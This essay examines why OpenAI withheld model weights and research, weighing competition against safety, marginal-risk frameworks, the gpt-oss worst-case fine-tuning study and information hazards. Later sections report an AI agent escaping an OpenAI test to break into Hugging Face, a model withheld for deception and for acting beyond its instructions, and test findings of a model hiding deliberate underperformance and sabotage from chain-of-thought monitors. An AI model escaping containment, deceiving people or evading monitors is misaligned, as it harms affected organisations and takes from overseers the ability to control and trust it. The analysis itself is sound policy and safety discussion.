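Sutskever and Murati, who was then chief technology officer, discussed the same rival by text message that year. The court unsealed the messages in January 2026 as part of evidence that ran to thousands of pages, according to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Sutskever was uneasy that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati replied that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wrote that it should bring its technology to as many people as possible and, in the long term, improve its chance of "maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour about Stability,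 saying this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

Heath dates the texts only to 2022, so it isn't clear whether Sutskever and Murati wrote them before or after Altman's email, or whether they meant the model he described. Murati objected to the haste. She wanted to reduce competition as well, but she cared about reaching more people and was thinking further ahead than the next few weeks.

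Altman's email can be read as a plan to limit proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to more developers. If OpenAI gave away a model good enough for most hobbyists and small companies, another laboratory would get less attention for releasing a similar one, and investors would have less reason to fund it. Fewer laboratories would then grow large enough to build and release much stronger models. OpenAI had also seen two years of GPT-3 misuse, so it might have prepared its model for release more carefully than a newcomer would. Someone worried about dangerous AI could support such a plan in good conscience.

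But the plan would have guaranteed the release of one model at about GPT-3's level to discourage the release of others at that level. If such a model was safe to release, there was little safety reason to stop Stability from releasing one, and if it was dangerous, OpenAI should not have released one either. In 2020 the company had said that an API felt "inherently safer". The plan makes sense as a safety measure only if the worry was the stronger models that Stability and others might build later. Altman may well have had those in mind, but the passage mentions neither stronger models nor any harm.

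The other reading is that OpenAI wanted to weaken its rivals, which requires no added assumptions. It explains why the release had to come before Stability's and why Altman saw an advantage in making it harder for new laboratories to raise money. It also fits Sutskever's wish to "hurt" a particular company. OpenAI would have given up little by releasing the model, because it already had a much better one. Heath quotes a deposition in which Helen Toner, a former board member, said that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022.

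Another exchange from October 2022, also in Heath's column, supports this second reading. Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor who sat on its board, had co-founded a rival laboratory, Inflection, and Sutskever told colleagues he felt "betrayed". Altman replied that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Brockman said he would ask Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, whether he wanted to buy OpenAI shares on the condition that he did not invest in "AGI/big model competitors". The exchange took place in the same month as Altman's email to the board, and none of the three men mentioned safety in the messages Heath quotes.

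The messages do not prove that safety played no part, because someone who thinks fewer AGI projects would make the world safer might have made the same plans. But the leaders were writing to one another and to their own board, where they had no reason to hide a concern for safety, and they wrote about Stability, funding and their lead. Unless other parts of the evidence are very different, a wish to weaken rivals explains their plans better than safety does.

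The plan also helps explain Sutskever's statement to The Verge the following March. In 2022 he had complained that OpenAI was putting too little effort into open source. He could hold both views if he thought only powerful models were too dangerous to release, and he soon said so.

### GPT-4 and "the competitive phase"

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains in one sentence why the company withheld technical details, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." The report lists competition first, but OpenAI again did not say which reason weighed more.

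OpenAI added that it planned to give technical details to more outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". This was an unusual admission that OpenAI was weighing its commercial interest against the public's interest in understanding the model. The plan also implied that at least some of the details were safe to share with people OpenAI trusted.

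What the company did publish gives a hint about its priorities. In one section of the report, OpenAI described how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, before training finished. It trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing used for training and L is the loss. The constant c is the part of the loss that more computing can't remove, while a and b describe how quickly the rest shrinks as computing grows. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately. But OpenAI plotted the results on a scale that set GPT-4's computing to 1, so readers could see that the method worked but not how much computing GPT-4 had needed.

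OpenAI told its rivals that the outcome of a huge training run could be forecast, but withheld the figures that would have helped them match GPT-4. This looks more like commercial caution than fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Forecasting makes a huge training run a much smaller financial risk, so if OpenAI had mainly feared that speedup, it might have kept the result to itself. The evidence is not strong, though. Researchers had been publishing similar scaling curves for years, so the result gave away little, and OpenAI argued that predicting what future models will be able to do is itself important for safety.

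Sutskever ranked the two reasons more clearly in a talk at Stanford University. In a clip from the talk, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (26 April 2023), he first argued that openness stops power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI. He then gave two reasons against it, "near-term commercial incentives" and a longer-term argument about danger. To illustrate the danger, he imagined telling an AI to set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and gathering the results. He thought open-sourcing less capable models was "a great thing", but said that at some level of capability it would be "obviously irresponsible".

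The interviewer then asked whether this reasoning had driven OpenAI to close its models, or whether the company had closed them because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that the current level of capability was "still not that high", so safety had not driven the decision. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said. He expected safety to become the obvious and immediate reason as models grew more capable.

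He went further here than in his interview with The Verge six weeks earlier, because he also said that open-sourcing was good when capability was low. If GPT-4's capability was "still not that high", then by his own standard safety did not require OpenAI to keep it closed. He did not address the suggestion about Microsoft, so it is unclear whether "competitive" meant keeping ahead of other laboratories, satisfying an investor or both.

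Sutskever's answer is probably the best single piece of evidence about why OpenAI closed GPT-4. As chief scientist, he knew how the company had reached its decision. The interviewer offered him a more flattering explanation, that OpenAI had closed its models to protect the public, and he turned it down. Others also made the decision, and they may have worried more about safety than he did. Even so, he had little to gain by exaggerating the role of competition.

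OpenAI gave a similar assessment of the danger a year later, when it told the US government that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". It cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which had found no significant marginal risk beyond what people could already do without the model. OpenAI's work against the state-backed hackers shows that it still had a reason to keep the weights and, with them, control of the model. But it is hard to see how publishing the number of parameters would have helped a hacker.

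### "Open source" leaves the certificate

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI of betraying an open-source mission, so the wording of its founding papers mattered. In its original certificate of incorporation, OpenAI pledged to "seek to open source technology". It later changed this wording, and The Verge describes an exhibit in which the corporation will instead "seek to distribute" the technology. The new wording suited OpenAI's later business, since a company can distribute a technology by selling access to it.

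The exhibit that The Verge dates to 8 December 2015, when the original certificate was filed, is probably a later version. Its text describes OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is how the company put its mission in the 2018 charter. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* also quotes the founding document as referring to "charitable and/or educational purposes", while The Verge's text has only "charitable purposes".

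In her closing argument, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy seems to have told the jury why OpenAI dropped the words "open source". KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's running account of the trial, reports in a one-sentence summary that Altman "said in 2022 OpenAI publicly amended its certification" to remove the open-source mission, and that the reason for not being open source was to avoid accelerating competitors' progress.

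If Eddy said this, OpenAI's lawyer gave competition as the reason in open court. But the summary is a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer's account of something Altman had said, with no indication of where he said it, and 2022 could be the year of either the amendment or Altman's remark. Eddy also had a legal reason to mention a public amendment. OpenAI (2025) had argued in a pretrial motion that Musk brought his fraud claims too late, and a public amendment would have helped show that he could have known about the change years earlier. According to KTVU, the judge told jurors that what lawyers say is not fact. Eddy's reported remark is consistent with Altman's 2022 email and what Sutskever said at Stanford, but without a transcript it adds little to that evidence.

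KTVU's account of Brockman's testimony needs checking. KTVU reported that an OpenAI lawyer asked him whether the company open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, and that Brockman answered "No." Yet OpenAI open-sourced Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing learning programs, in 2016, almost two years before Musk left. Either the reporter shortened the question, or Brockman took "technology" to mean something narrower, such as OpenAI's most advanced systems.

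OpenAI's lawyers raised safety as well as competition. In cross-examination, William Savitt confronted Musk with his "yup" to Sutskever's 2016 email about the danger of open-sourcing everything. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reported that Musk also conceded that xAI, his own AI company, had not open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok, but said that it would. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its verdict. The case therefore did not resolve the dispute about openness.

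## The argument that powerful AI is too dangerous to open-source

Sutskever said that OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed because of competition, but he may still have been right that powerful AI will be too dangerous to open-source. He never gave the full argument, but its steps appear in his interview with The Verge, his talk at Stanford and other statements by OpenAI and its leaders. The argument is strongest if "open-source" means releasing a model's weights, and in that form it runs as follows.

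1. AI will at some point become extremely powerful.
2. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can use them for any purpose and nobody can recall them.
3. Past some threshold of capability, releasing the weights does more harm than good.
4. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access to the model avoids most of that harm.

It follows that developers should keep the weights of any model past the threshold and, at most, sell access to it.

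This argument is about future models, and by Sutskever's own account at Stanford, it did not justify closing the models of 2023. Someone could extend it to GPT-4 by adding that other developers would have used its weights to build dangerous systems sooner. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The claim about selling access also affects where the threshold lies. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would do 100 units of good and 60 of harm, while selling access would do 80 of good and 10 of harm. Releasing the weights would do more good than harm, by 40 units, but selling access would be better still, by 70. If B is the benefit of each policy and H the harm, a developer should release the weights only when

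B(weights) − B(access) > H(weights) − H(access)

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 50, so the developer should keep the weights private. A developer can therefore have reason to close a model well before releasing it would do more harm than good. But this depends on access being a good substitute for the weights, and Sutskever said little about that.

### Power and marginal risk

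The 2023 forecast that AI would become extremely powerful has largely come true in computer security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. When experts tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found flaws in both and worked out how to exploit them.

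Critics of the argument can accept all this. Their best objection is that the danger a release adds also depends on what is already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, or find the same help in a library, releasing another model makes little difference to them. The added danger is called the marginal risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing it.

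*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the framework's six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, works out how large it is without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of how much releasing the weights would add to the threat, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and mail filters catch many of these emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so an assessor might find that a new open model adds little risk. The assessor could reach a very different conclusion about a model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software.

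Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. This weakens both confident claims that open models add danger and confident claims that they add none. The dispute then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of openness can argue that people should not give up the benefits the paper describes, including more competition and a wider distribution of decision-making power, for a danger nobody has measured. Sutskever's side can reply that a developer can release weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. That reply seems right when the possible harm is very large, but it is weak for a model that could at worst produce more spam.

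Assessing only marginal risk also has a problem, because small increases add up. If each new open model is 5 per cent more capable than the last, and assessors approve every release because the increase is small, open models will be more than twice as capable after 15 releases, although nobody approved a large step. Looking only at marginal risk also lets the least cautious developer set the standard, since one reckless release makes every later release of a similar model look harmless.

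### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the marginal risk of its own gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers usually assessed open models by reporting how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain a model to behave differently. The OpenAI team therefore acted as an attacker would and tried to find out how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become.

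OpenAI's researchers imagined a technically skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release these altered models. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI's framework tracks, because they judged that gpt-oss was not close to a high level of ability in it.

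The team compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3 to test absolute danger, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To test marginal risk, the team also compared the altered models, in biology only, with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

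On the team's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 at questions about practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and worse on everything else. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often only slightly. Its lead was clearest on a new test built from 52 laboratory protocols that specialists had used and that could not be found online. Even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better on that test than the other open-weight models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in further tests that the altered model was on average about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

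The extra training did little to improve the model's ability to break into computers. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and all the models scored zero on simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. On professional-level puzzles, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. Most of the failures had little to do with security. For example, the model managed its time badly and gave up too early on promising approaches.

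Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Because the team did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, it probably understated how dangerous they could become and so overstated what gpt-oss added. But the team also used a small training dataset and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI employees were also judging their own company's product, although outside groups gave them feedback.

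The study is compatible with Sutskever's argument, since he favoured open-sourcing less capable models. It also shows how a developer might check whether a model has reached his threshold. But the researchers warned that a series of releases could gradually take open models to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk. They also wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Both warnings look better founded now that a closed model has reached Critical.

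### Weights that nobody can recall

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that OpenAI also signed, supports open weights but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The disagreement is over who benefits. If anyone can use the weights, so can people who defend against attacks, and they may need a model that no company can restrict.

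In July 2026, according to Willison, an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines instead.

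Willison thinks this helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. It also challenges the view that API access gives honest users all they need, since Hugging Face had access but not permission for the task. Running the model on its own systems also kept the sensitive data there, which an externally hosted service cannot easily do.

One reply is that developers can give vetted defenders fuller access, and they have begun to do so. In October 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (2026) opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's safeguards block participants' requests less often. The programme would help an organisation that had applied and qualified before it was attacked, but it would do much less for a small firm that had never heard of it before discovering an intrusion.

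A better reply is that GLM-5.2 did not have to be among the most powerful models to be useful. Sutskever's argument applies only to models above the threshold, so the incident supports releasing capable models below it and leaves open whether anyone should release a model like Astra. Anyone arguing for Astra's release would have to show that defenders would gain more from its weights than attackers would.

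In his September interview with Stratechery, Brockman said attackers can use something off the shelf, while defenders have to persuade colleagues and executives before they can act. OpenAI therefore wants a "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders have new capabilities before attackers get them. A developer that releases weights to everyone at once gives defenders no such head start. But Brockman admitted that tight restrictions on access had delayed defenders, so closing a model can also waste their head start.

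The strength of the objection depends on the kind of danger. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days and send the fix to millions of computers. Making people immune to a new disease takes much longer, even if an open model helps design the vaccine. Helping defenders is therefore a serious reason to release models that are good at computer security, but a much weaker reason to release models that could help someone start an epidemic.

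### Who decides where the threshold is

In the clip published by Stanford eCorner, Sutskever acknowledged that people could debate where the threshold lies, but he did not say who should settle it. He also spoke of capability as a single scale, but a model can be very good at breaking into computers and poor at biology. In practice there would have to be several thresholds, and a model that passed any one of them might be too dangerous to release.

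So far, developers have largely drawn these lines themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds based on computing power, but states that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to press for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, which suggests that governments had not yet agreed on them.

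The objection is that nobody has established how capable a model must be before releasing its weights is too dangerous, and that the companies making this judgement have an interest in the answer. A company that sells access gains if people believe open weights become dangerous at a low level of capability. If it wants to release an open-weight model of its own, it gains from a higher threshold. OpenAI has been in both positions within three years. That doesn't make its judgements false, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check them.

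Sutskever can fairly reply that a line may exist even if nobody knows exactly where. Doctors disagree about the dose at which some drugs become dangerous, yet few people think pharmacies should sell every drug without a prescription. This reply addresses the complaint about vagueness but not the one about who decides, since drug companies do not get the final say on which of their products need a prescription. The joint proposal of May 2023, which Sutskever signed, would have given an international authority some of this power over the most capable systems.

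The threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release can also change. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed those flaws, so weights that would be reckless to release this year might be fairly safe to release in three years. For this kind of danger, Sutskever's argument supports a delay more clearly than permanent secrecy, which it would support only where defences cannot catch up.

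### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Two companies acted in 2026 as though AI had passed the threshold in computer security. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), who thought the restriction was justified, reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

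Anthropic already kept its weights private, and it now withheld ordinary paid access as well. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released closed frontier models. If Anthropic was right that selling general access was too risky, releasing the weights would have been even riskier, because Anthropic could not have chosen the users or monitored what they did.

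Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar judgement about part of Astra's abilities. OpenAI released the model to paying customers in September but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Its main protections for Astra included monitoring and the power to stop a task, and neither would work on a copy running on a stranger's computer. OpenAI therefore probably could not release Astra's weights now and still meet its own standard.

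Both companies had something to gain from saying that their models were dangerously good. A restricted launch attracts attention, and Carvão notes that Anthropic backed its programme with $100 million in usage credits, which would also introduce large customers to the model. But the people who maintain the software can check the flaws, so this evidence doesn't depend on the companies' good faith. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Models therefore seem to have reached Sutskever's threshold in computer security about three years after he described it. This is no reason to think that GPT-4 had reached it, or that every open model released since then was a mistake.

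### Access as a substitute for weights

Selling access works as a safety measure because the developer can control how people use the model. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software to detect abuse, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with computer attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's refusals, though the other protections might have caught some of those. Someone who had the weights could remove the refusals and would face no other protection.

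OpenAI's own researchers have treated closed access as an imperfect safeguard. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without the usual refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the closed model, either by tricking it or by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If people can easily trick a model, the difference in harm between selling access and releasing weights is smaller than it looks. Some difference remains because a developer selling access can still notice a pattern of misuse, close an account and fix the weakness.

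Access without weights also limits customers, who cannot freely study the inside of the model, keep using a version that the developer has retired, or run it where the developer cannot see their data. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to computer security. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

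Developers can provide some of these benefits without releasing weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considered other ways to pursue the same goals. For instance, a developer could let outside researchers examine a model closely under supervision, or promise to keep old versions running. Such arrangements can allow nearly the same practical uses as open weights, but the developer remains free to withdraw any of them.

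### Power in the hands of the builder

Sutskever himself had named the danger of concentrated power as the case for openness. As AI becomes more powerful, a criminal could do more damage with the weights, but the few companies that have them also gain more power. The premise that AI will be extremely potent therefore doesn't by itself justify keeping the weights closed. Sutskever also needed to show that misuse by many people would be worse than control by a few, and he only asserted it.

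There is a reasonable case for his conclusion. Governments, courts and journalists can watch a few companies more easily than millions of anonymous users, and a government can take power away from a company but cannot recall weights. Open weights also spread power less evenly than people sometimes suppose, because running a very large model takes a lot of hardware. The biggest beneficiaries of a release may be those who already own data centres. A powerful company can also use a release to protect its position, as Altman planned to do against Stability AI in 2022.

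But this case depends on outsiders being willing and able to restrain the companies. If AI becomes as powerful as Sutskever expected, a government might find it very hard to restrain a company that controls it, or might act together with that company. Keeping the most powerful models in a few hands does not prevent the "AGI dictatorship" that he and Brockman had wanted to avoid, even if everyone involved has good intentions now.

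API access lets many people use a model but leaves control with the developer, which sets the price, decides which tasks to permit and can cut off any customer. Competition gives customers some protection, because a customer refused by one company may be able to go to another. That protection is weaker if only two or three companies have good enough models and all of them block the same kind of work.

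Restricting access for safety can also make it more unequal. Apart from the Linux Foundation, the partners Anthropic announced for Project Glasswing were mostly very large companies. Choosing them made sense because flaws in their products affect many people, but it also let some of the world's most powerful firms use the model before their smaller competitors.

OpenAI's leaders have relied most on "open" meaning that the benefits of AI are shared, but this answers the objection even less well. Suppose one company has the only AI capable of designing new medicines and gives every medicine away. Sick people everywhere benefit greatly, but the company still decides which diseases to work on and can stop giving whenever it likes. People who worry about concentrated power are worried about that control, however generous the company is.

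Brockman seems to take this argument seriously. He told Stratechery that it was very important that dangerous computer skills were not "locked up forever in a small number of labs", and that a broad distribution of power was part of OpenAI's mission. He was about to launch a closed model at the time. His position is consistent if developers restrict each new capability for a while, let defenders prepare, and then allow it to spread. This is a better answer than API access alone, because it ends the developers' control. However, somebody must decide when to lift the restrictions, and a company that profits from selling access has a reason to delay.

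### GPT-6.1 Astra and the danger of closed release

Sutskever's argument is mainly about what people might do with a powerful model, but in September 2026 OpenAI held back a closed model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model itself might behave. The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

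This case differs from that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could make safer by choosing its users carefully, because the main worry was that the wrong people would use it. Choosing users helps much less if the model deceives honest people or does things they never asked for. For Astra's release earlier that month, OpenAI had already distinguished the two dangers and noted that a model can take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

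The GPT-6.1 decision extends Sutskever's argument to closed release and weakens one of its premises. Keeping the weights private prevents much of the harm from malicious users, but less of the harm from a model that misbehaves by itself. Open release would still be worse, because a company can watch a misbehaving model on its own computers and switch it off, but nobody could do this for thousands of private copies.

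That advantage depends on being able to see what the model is doing, and OpenAI has found signs that this is becoming harder. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught. These tests were artificial, and OpenAI found that Astra generally broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if the trend continues, a developer that keeps the weights private will have less of the control that is supposed to make closed models safer.

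A company also cannot count on each new model behaving better than the last. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never tried. Four weeks later, OpenAI withheld Astra's successor because it had gone beyond its instructions.

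A developer can also cause harm without releasing anything. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and had not offered them to customers for hacking. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or with users. By the time she spoke, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

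## Whether published research is an information hazard

Sutskever's argument about danger applies better to finished models than to papers. Nobody can recall either once it is published, but building a model from a paper costs too much for most criminals, which leaves mainly large companies and governments. The alternatives to openness also differ, because a developer can sell access to a model while keeping its weights private, but can at most describe private methods in confidence to a few people it trusts.

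### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He did not try to assess how common or serious such hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling research an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether it should be published.

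Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Specific details create a data hazard. His examples are the genetic sequence of a deadly germ and the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. In AI, the full recipe for a very capable model, including its mixture of training data, architecture and training settings, would be a data hazard.

A general idea can be hazardous even without details. Bostrom called this an idea hazard and gave the example of the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The discovery that language models keep improving as developers make them larger is an idea of this kind.

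An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and may not know which would work best, so a list of the most worrying ones shortens the search. A laboratory that publishes a list of crimes its chatbot could help with creates this hazard, even if every item is familiar.

Bostrom also observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others repeat it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4. It withheld the data, in Bostrom's sense, for reasons of competition and safety. But it could not sell the model without revealing that its approach worked, because any subscriber could see what a large language model could now do. Rivals still had to work out the details, but they knew the work was worth funding.

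Brockman's account of ChatGPT in his Stratechery interview suggests that a launch can reveal a lot without a paper. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and Brockman says it was obvious from the first conversation that the model would change the world. OpenAI largely kept that knowledge to itself for about six months. Meanwhile, in November, it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. Brockman had not expected people to love that model, and OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use it. The launch showed both OpenAI and its rivals how many people wanted a chatbot.

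Keeping details secret can still delay rivals. A state that knows a fission bomb is possible must still enrich uranium, and a lab that knows GPT-4 exists must still train its own model. But the delay is shortest for the most capable rivals, who can best work out the missing steps. Concealment may even help them a little. Bostrom warned that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and study it harder.

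Bostrom also classified hazards by the harm they do, which helps to explain OpenAI's stated reasons. In an enemy hazard, information strengthens someone who threatens us. In a competitiveness hazard, it strengthens a competitor, who may mean no harm. His example is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. A firm's loss of intellectual property is a special case of this hazard. Sutskever was describing a competitiveness hazard when he told his Stanford audience that OpenAI was in "the competitive phase". A company's training method can therefore be an information hazard even if disclosing it is likely to harm only the company's shareholders.

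### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Research that helps people misuse a technology may also help others guard against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which effect is larger.

Attackers gain only if they can use the research and would not otherwise have had it. As a simplification, let a be the chance that an attacker can apply the published knowledge, and d the chance that the attacker would have got it anyway. The help that publication gives is then roughly

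a × (1 − d)

Suppose an amateur has a 5 per cent chance of being able to use a paper and no chance of discovering its contents alone. Multiplying the chance of use by the chance of not discovering the contents independently gives 0.05. A state laboratory could certainly use the paper but has a 90 per cent chance of discovering the contents without it, which gives 0.1. A competent criminal group with a 60 per cent chance of using the paper and a 20 per cent chance of discovering the contents gets 0.48. Publication therefore gives the most help to the group in the middle range of ability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

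Which groups benefit from a release depends on what the laboratory shares. A scientific insight helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

Defenders benefit from published research if they learn something new from it, if a remedy exists and if they can spread that remedy easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a patch is quick to write and easy to distribute. Security researchers therefore tend to publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

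In other fields, published research is harder to defend against. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have been worse, since it would have helped a country build bombs without helping its neighbours defend against them.

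Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembled the locks more than the software. They described criminals who had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in voices they recognise, a useful habit that can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes mistake real voices for fakes, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

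They compared only how much publishing helps deliberate misuse with how much it helps protect against it. They left out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of publishing, so a paper that slightly helps attackers might still be worth publishing. They also left out structural dangers such as military instability, which could make publication worse than their framework suggests.

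Their contrast with computer security has become less clear since 2020, because some of the most dangerous abilities of models like Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are in finding software flaws. Defenders benefit when those flaws are disclosed, but a hospital can install a patch without knowing how anyone trained the model that found the flaw. Publishing the training method would mainly help someone who wanted to build another such model. So it makes sense for a developer to report flaws promptly and keep the training method private.

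Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with judging each release by its marginal risk. Their rule stops laboratories from using each other as a reason to publish. But when others really will publish, a laboratory that withholds a paper delays the result by a few months at most, and its readers lose the paper. The rule is most persuasive for a laboratory well ahead of the field, because withholding its work can make a real difference.

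### GPT-2 as a test case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for running it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

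OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The experiment was mostly in withholding a model and the tools to build it, since the paper explained the central ideas. OpenAI said it could not easily have gone further because the techniques were so basic to AI research that nobody could control them "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

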